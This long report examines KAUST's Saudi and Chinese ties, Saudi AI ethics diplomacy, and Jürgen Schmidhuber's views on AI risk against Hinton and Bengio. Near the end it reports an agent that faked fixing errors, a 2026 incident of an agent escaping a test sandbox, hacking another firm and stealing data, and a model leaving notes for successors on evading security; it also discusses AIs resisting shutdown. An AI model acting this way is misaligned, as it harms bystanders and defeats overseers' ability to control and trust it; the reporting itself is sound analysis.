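KAUST's position had changed by autumn 2024, when Edward Byrne, who became president that year, indicated that the university would cut its Chinese ties if they endangered its access to American chips, according to GZERO Media's *A Saudi tech institute chooses the US over China*. SDAIA was then waiting for American approval to buy 5,000 Nvidia chips for an Arabic language model. Other parts of the state continued to work with China. In May 2024 an Aramco fund invested in Zhipu AI, a Chinese competitor of OpenAI (Al-Monitor, 2024).

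In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced a rule that would have capped chip sales to most countries, including Saudi Arabia. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply, and turned to agreements with individual governments and buyers. To get its chips, HUMAIN had to phase out equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and give up its stakes in Chinese technology platforms, according to Responsible Statecraft. Staff at KAUST had warned two years earlier that Chinese links might keep the university from getting chips, so they had judged American policy fairly well. The approvals of November 2025 applied only to HUMAIN, and other Saudi buyers, including KAUST, still needed a licence.

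### Surveillance, repression and academic freedom

American officials justified the chip controls partly on human-rights grounds, since advanced chips can make repression more effective. Owen Daniels of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, told DW in 2023 that there were fears about authoritarian states using AI this way. ChinaTalk's *China and the Middle East* reports that the Chinese company SenseTime has promised to help build surveillance systems at Neom, the new city Saudi Arabia is building in the desert. The United States has blacklisted SenseTime over the surveillance of Uyghurs. HUMAIN is planning a large data-centre campus at Neom.

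In 2022 a Saudi court sentenced Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at the University of Leeds, to 34 years in prison for her posts on Twitter. Amnesty International campaigned for her, later courts shortened the sentence, and she left prison in 2025. When Riyadh hosted the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum in December 2024, the government opened it with a call for a global agreement to make AI accountable, transparent and fair. Computer Weekly reported that rights groups called this hypocritical in a country that imprisons people for decades for what they say. The government also proposed a worldwide digital identity system as the basis for trustworthy AI. Such a system could make public services easier to use, but it would also help a government identify the writers of anonymous posts.

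The crown prince has conceded part of the criticism. When Fox News asked him in September 2023 about a retired teacher sentenced to death over online posts, he called the sentence shameful and blamed bad laws, which he said he was changing. An appeal court later replaced the death sentence with 30 years in prison.

None of these cases involves KAUST, so the objection to working there is indirect. Part of it is that skills and methods developed at the university can serve the police as well as hospitals. Ghanem, for example, helped create ActivityNet, a widely used collection of videos for teaching programs to recognise what people are doing. Such programs can find a goal in a football match or pick out a protester in a crowd. This is true of video research anywhere, but Saudi Arabia has fewer independent courts and newspapers to limit how the state uses it.

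KAUST's other contribution is reputation. It hoped that Schmidhuber's name would add "gravitas", and critics object to this kind of benefit to the state. KAUST's best-known answer is still Chameau's 2015 reply to the Nobel laureates that the university stays out of politics. Its professors have good reason to stay out of politics too. They don't have tenure and government ministers sit on the board, so they have little protection if they criticise the government. This limits academic freedom even if KAUST never censors a research paper.

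In his defence, Schmidhuber told Tian that Saudi money benefits everyone through open-source results. The claim is largely fair, since other groups can read *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and build on it without dealing with Saudi Arabia. It is also a good answer to the criticism that the kingdom is buying research for itself alone. But the Saudi police can use openly published methods too, and open publication does not settle whether Schmidhuber's presence helps the government's image or whether the partnership does more for Saudi students than for the state's reputation.

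### Saudi positions on AI ethics and safety

The Saudi government presents itself abroad as a supporter of careful AI governance. In November 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration with 27 other countries and the European Union. The declaration warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. It committed its signatories to cooperate on the risks but set no binding rules.

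At home, SDAIA has adopted seven ethical principles, which Al-Eqtisadiah's *منتدى أخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي يبحث حوكمة القطاع من الرياض* (2026) lists as fairness, security, humanity, social and environmental benefit, reliability and safety, transparency, and accountability. Freedom of expression, the main concern of the rights groups in 2024, is not one of the seven. SDAIA is also an awkward body to apply the principles because its job includes promoting AI. Its strategy chief said in September 2026 that Saudi Arabia was moving to an "AI-first" approach, in which designers consider AI from the start of every new service, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *DeepFest Highlights Saudi Arabia's Next Phase of AI Adoption on Third Day* (2026).

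Later that month Riyadh hosted UNESCO's fourth Global Forum on the Ethics of AI. More than 60 ministers and international representatives attended, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, UNESCO, ICAIRE Call for Stronger International Cooperation on AI Ethics* (2026). Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and ICAIRE, a research and ethics centre whose board SDAIA's president chairs, issued a joint statement after a closed meeting of ministers. UNESCO's deputy head, Åsa Regnér, said governance was struggling to keep up with AI, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026). SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, wanted countries to share principles but fit their policies to their own priorities and cultures. Many governments would agree, and a country with few AI experts can hardly copy the European Union's rules. But this approach also lets a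 government sign a principle on accountability and then decide for itself whom its police answer to.

On 26 November, Obaid (2026) reported the latest of these appeals in *Saudi Arabia calls for continued human oversight over AI advances at UN*. The appeal is somewhat at odds with what Schmidhuber said in 2023 at the launch of KAUST's summer programme with SDAIA. He predicted that almost all intelligence would one day be outside human brains and that AI would "eventually transcend humankind and even biology", and he called it a privilege to witness the beginning of this.

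## Schmidhuber on AI and human extinction, 2011 to 2026

Schmidhuber had been making such predictions for decades before he made them at KAUST. He has never doubted that machines will become much smarter than people, and he expects them to spread through the solar system, the galaxy and then the visible universe, where humans cannot follow. Many people who fear AI also expect it to surpass human intelligence, but Schmidhuber denies that either prediction is a reason for alarm. He told Tian in 2024 that he had held these views since his teens and that the only change was that more people were listening.

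### 2011: "Low for the next few months"

In 2011 a member of LessWrong, an online forum that discussed AI risk well before most researchers did, emailed questions to AI experts and posted their replies. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Schmidhuber put the probability that badly made AI would wipe out humanity at "Low for the next few months". That was probably a joke, and he gave no estimate for any longer period. But he rated the probability that an AI of human level or below could turn itself into a massively superhuman one within hours or days as "High for the next few decades". His main reason was that his own group's work seemed to him nearly good enough, including the Gödel machine, which still has no practical version in 2026.

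Schmidhuber was also asked whether researchers should first learn to make AI provably friendly. Citing one of his papers, he replied that all such attempts "seem doomed". He argued that once somebody publishes a workable recipe for a self-improving AI that accepts any goal, many users would give it different goals, some of which would conflict with human ones. Physics and the supply of resources would then determine which goals help AIs multiply, and the survivors would define in hindsight which values were good.

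That passage is hardly optimistic, and LessWrong users have argued since about whether it predicts human extinction. One commenter thought that such a prediction required two further assumptions, that smarter machines would end up in control and that losing control would soon be fatal to people, whether or not the machines were hostile. Schmidhuber has since more or less accepted the first assumption, but his case for calm depends on rejecting the second.

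The commenters in 2011 had a more immediate objection, that anyone who finds such a recipe should keep it secret. When a Reddit user raised this in March 2015, Schmidhuber asked whether it would be better if "some single guy" had it, according to FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA*. His question is fair, since a private monopoly on superhuman AI would be dangerous too, but there are options between one owner and everybody. Governments, for example, have kept the details of nuclear weapons from most of the world for eighty years without restricting them to one person.

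Another commenter noticed that Schmidhuber expected both very fast self-improvement and many rival AIs, which are hard to reconcile. If an AI doubled its abilities every day, a rival one week behind would have less than 1 per cent of those abilities. Somebody replied that the world is large, that powerful institutions already exist, and that an AI without a body would face many practical obstacles. This is reasonable as long as robots remain clumsy, but in that case people are safe mainly because of slow hardware rather than the number of AIs.

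### 2015 to 2018: ants, asteroids and curiosity

On Reddit, Schmidhuber also guessed that there was "no lasting way of controlling" systems much smarter than humans that pursue their own goals. He hoped their goals would seldom conflict with ours. He wrote that creatures are mostly interested in those they can compete or work with, so politicians care about other politicians and goats about other goats. People, he noted, are much smarter than ants and leave most of them alone. He also argued that superhuman AIs would have better places to go than Earth, which gets less than a billionth of the Sun's light and has oxygen that rusts robots, while the asteroid belt has material for countless robot factories.

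The figures are sound, but they describe where a machine civilisation might end up, and people would first have to survive its early growth. The first self-copying factories would be built on Earth, near existing mines and power stations. Humanity uses roughly a nine-thousandth of the energy in the sunlight that reaches the planet. A machine economy that started at our present energy use could therefore double about 13 times before it needed more than the Earth receives, and people would lose their farmland long before the thirteenth doubling. Moving to the asteroids makes sense once it is cheaper than building another factory on Earth. Even then, an AI that tries to acquire as many resources as it can has no obvious reason to leave the Earth unused.

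The ant example has a similar weakness. People spare ants because they take little that people want and are tiresome to kill. Animals that needed the same land as farmers did much worse. When The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017) raised the fate of the Neanderthals, Schmidhuber said humans would not go the same way and pointed out that there are still plenty of frogs. He then conceded that people had exterminated many species by accident, but added that at least there would be no silly war like the one in *The Matrix*. But the LessWrong commenter was worried about just this kind of accident, in the way that a fish species can die out because people wanted a dam.

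Schmidhuber expects peace because he thinks fights come from shared goals. He told the consulting firm BCG the same year, in *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, that superintelligent AIs would therefore mostly concern themselves with one another. Hinton's best-known argument is a direct reply. An AI that can plan will set itself subgoals, and getting more control is a useful subgoal for almost any final goal. An AI that designs drugs and one that explores asteroids both need electricity and computers, and neither can finish its work if somebody switches it off. They would therefore compete with people for control and resources even if their final goals had nothing to do with ours. At least early on, people could also switch an AI off or build a rival to replace it, which ants cannot do to us, so the AI has a reason to pay attention to people.

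In December 2018 Schmidhuber told the podcaster Lex Fridman, in *Godel Machines, Meta-Learning, and LSTMs*, that AIs, as curious scientists, would at first be fascinated by life and by the civilisation that produced them. Once they understood both, they would lose interest, and people would have a kind of "protection through lack of interest". His argument relies on the AIs' curiosity to keep people safe at first and on their lack of interest later. Neither looks reliable, because biologists are fascinated by mice and still keep them in cages, and AIs with no interest in people could still harm them by accident.

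*Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025), an episode of the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, took the curiosity argument further. It came out that January but used material from an earlier recording. According to the podcast's description, Schmidhuber argued that AI scientists would want to protect life because they would be fascinated by their own origins. The argument has some merit, because a living civilisation keeps producing new data. But a curious AI might learn all it wants from a small sample of people, or from experiments that harm them. In the account he gave Fridman, the fascination is also temporary.

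He also told Fridman to expect trillions of different AIs, competing in niches that appear and vanish quickly, with no single AI in charge. Competition might well stop one AI from seizing everything, but it is less clear that it would help humans. The European empires kept one another in check for centuries, and that did little for the people whose land they were competing for.

Schmidhuber has admitted that nobody can know much about the future of AI and humanity. On Reddit in 2015, after describing what computers might do by 2035, he wrote that he had "no idea what is going to happen". He has also compared a person predicting humanity's future to a single neuron predicting what its brain will do. These admissions weaken his case, because he cannot be confident that superhuman AIs will be harmless if he cannot foresee what they will do.

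### 2023 and 2024: bombs, buyers and babies

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. That May, Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June, Schmidhuber said on Machine Learning Street Talk that some of the letter-writers just wanted attention, because AI dystopias get more of it than documentaries about healthcare. Some may have been seeking attention, but that doesn't affect whether they are right, just as his quarrel over credit doesn't affect whether he is right. He also granted in the interview that nobody can prove we will be safe forever.

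His favourite comparison is with the hydrogen bomb. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, an audience question session held by the Spanish bank BBVA in November 2024, Schmidhuber (2024) said that no AI weapon in view was remotely as destructive as "sixty-year-old technology", which could wipe out most of civilisation within two hours. He is right about present weapons, and he was careful to tell Tian that AI poses no new existential threat "currently". But the people who signed the 2023 statement also feared nuclear war, and mentioned it in the same sentence. Their warning is about machines that do not exist yet, which Schmidhuber himself expects within decades and which, unlike warheads, might look for ways around the people guarding them.

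He also argued in 2023 that new weapons, from sticks to rockets to drones, soon end up on both sides, so whoever attacks with AI will face AI in return. History partly supports this, though many peoples were conquered before they acquired guns. The argument also depends on defence being about as easy as attack. In computer security, an attacker needs only one hole that the defender failed to close, and a new virus can spread faster than anyone can make a vaccine. The argument also covers only people who use AI against one another, not an AI that neither side controls.

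The commercial argument is better. Schmidhuber estimated, without giving the BBVA audience a source, that 95 per cent of AI research aims to make life easier and 5 per cent to improve weapons. He argued that companies want to sell their products and people buy what they think is good for them, which creates a "tremendous bias" towards good AI. This will probably help for the next few years, since an assistant that cheats its owner will lose customers. But harmful products can still sell well, as leaded petrol did for half a century, because buyers can only react to what they notice and often don't mind harm to other people.

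The commercial argument also conflicts with what Schmidhuber said in 2011. He thought then that resources and competition would determine which goals prevailed. Human customers can influence that competition only while AIs need their money, and he does not expect this to last. The market that now rewards friendly AI would later reward machines that do not need customers. He told Tian that there would be "enormous commercial pressure" to build machines that mine their own materials, repair themselves and copy themselves, because their owners would become very rich.

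Tian also suggested that human-level AI may leave no room for trial and error. Schmidhuber answered that people might as well stop having children, because any baby could become a serial killer. If people bring up babies and AIs in "a friendly, rational, and responsible manner", he said, they greatly improve the odds. He had made the same comparison in 2017, when he admitted that parents cannot prove how a child will turn out, especially a child smarter than they are.

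Training does shape how AI models behave, as the comparison suggests, but a baby is born with a brain that evolved for life among other people, and no single bad child can kill everyone. AI developers also have to reward what they can measure. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine, built by Schmidhuber's own group, one agent wrote itself a repair function that marked an error as fixed without fixing it.

At the BBVA event he gave airbags as another example of an imperfect machine that societies accept. They occasionally kill someone but save so many more people that Spain made them compulsory, and he expects the same of AI in medicine and cars. Weighing deaths against lives saved is a sensible way to judge a device that fails often and on a small scale, because regulators can count both, but nobody would be left to do this after an extinction.

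Earlier at the same event, a man asked whether people could lose control of a self-aware AI. Schmidhuber said he did not have "exactly a reassuring message" but saw little reason to worry. He spent the rest of his answer explaining how a network that learns to predict the world also comes to represent itself. He regards this as a simple form of self-awareness, one that he says his laboratory has had since 1991. The explanation did not address the question about control.

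### What happened in 2026

Schmidhuber has not become more cautious. In March 2026 the institute AI4I hosted his lecture in Italy on the past, present, future and "far Future" of AI (AI4I, 2026). In July he told Der Spiegel that self-improving AI had only two limits, the speed of light and the available computing power. Schlak (2026) reports in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* that Schmidhuber thinks the real leap will come when robots can run the machines that build more robots.

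The same article describes an incident that OpenAI had disclosed the week before. An agent running on two of the company's models used a previously unknown trick to escape a protected test environment. It got onto the internet, broke into another AI company's system and stole data. Nobody found out for several days. Reuters, citing several sources, had also reported that an OpenAI model left notes on how future versions of itself could get round the company's security. It is unclear whether the same model was involved in both cases.

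The escape bears most directly on Schmidhuber's 2017 remark to The Hindu that artificial systems are in a sense "under control", because after a car crash, for example, engineers can trace which artificial neuron influenced which. Such tracing may explain a break-in afterwards, but it did not prevent this one or reveal it for days. The escape also counts against the argument that attackers and defenders will keep pace, since one of the leading AI companies could not contain its own agent, though a single incident is weak evidence about the balance over many years.

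The evidence for the commercial argument is mixed. The company that lost its data was a bystander, so its preferences as a customer could not have protected it. But OpenAI has since advertised a job preventing risks from self-improving systems, with a salary of up to $445,000, which suggests that embarrassment pushes companies towards safety.

If the report is accurate, the notes count against the hope that AIs will keep one another in check, because a model that helps its successors evade security is cooperating with them against the people in charge. The escape gives some support to Hinton's argument about subgoals, since internet access is useful for almost any task. But an agent may break out of a test without having any tendency to seek power over humanity.

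Schlak also reports that by that summer AI could speed up parts of its own software, but no model could make a complete, improved copy of itself. Zitong Yang, who had just finished a doctorate on AI self-improvement at Stanford and was about to join OpenAI, said that people still chose which part of the code to improve, and that models were not good enough at judging their own results. At Anthropic, AI wrote more than 80 per cent of the code, but developers had to check it line by line. These limits on what the models can do fit Schmidhuber's claim that AI is not an existential threat at present, but they do not show that anyone has brought the models up well. Schmidhuber himself expects AI to overcome the limits. Jeff Clune, whose start-up has raised more than $650 million to build self-improving AI, sees a 50 per cent chance of it within five years.

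None of this tests his claims about asteroids, ants or the curiosity of superhuman scientists, because the agents of 2026 cannot build their own factories or leave the Earth and are still far from the machine civilisation he has in mind. His claims could be true, but people would find out only after they had lost control.

### Schmidhuber, Hinton and Bengio

The warnings became stronger in the autumn of 2026. In September Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. In November Hinton said in Toronto that superintelligence was closer than expected and that we do not know how to keep it under control, according to Forbes Australia. Schmidhuber could agree with both claims, since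 he said in 2015 that lasting control was impossible and has expected superhuman AI for longer than almost anyone. They disagree about what such an AI would do, and on that question Hinton's argument about subgoals seems a safer guide than Schmidhuber's comparison with goats.

Bengio has a reputation for gloom, but in January 2026 he said that his new research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin", according to Goldman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*. At LawZero, a non-profit organisation he founded in 2025, he is working on what he calls a Scientist AI, which would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. He is optimistic about the method but not about the companies, and in October he urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI laboratories.

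Schmidhuber also wants an artificial scientist, but one that invents its own goals and experiments, as a baby does. He told the BBVA audience that AIs without this freedom will never be as smart as those that have it. If he is right, Bengio's cautious artificial scientist will fall behind its rivals, and somebody will build one with that freedom anyway. If he is wrong, people could have most of the discoveries without taking the risk. Researchers can investigate this disagreement before anyone builds a superhuman machine, but they can't do that with the argument about asteroids.

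The two sides also want different things. Hinton and Bengio treat the permanent loss of human control as a catastrophe in itself, while Schmidhuber sees the rise of machine intelligence as an event on the scale of the origin of life. He told Fridman that he would be surprised if humans were the last step in the evolution of the universe. He does worry about nuclear war, partly because he thinks humans may be the first in this part of the universe to get so far. If they destroy themselves now, he said, the whole universe may develop differently.
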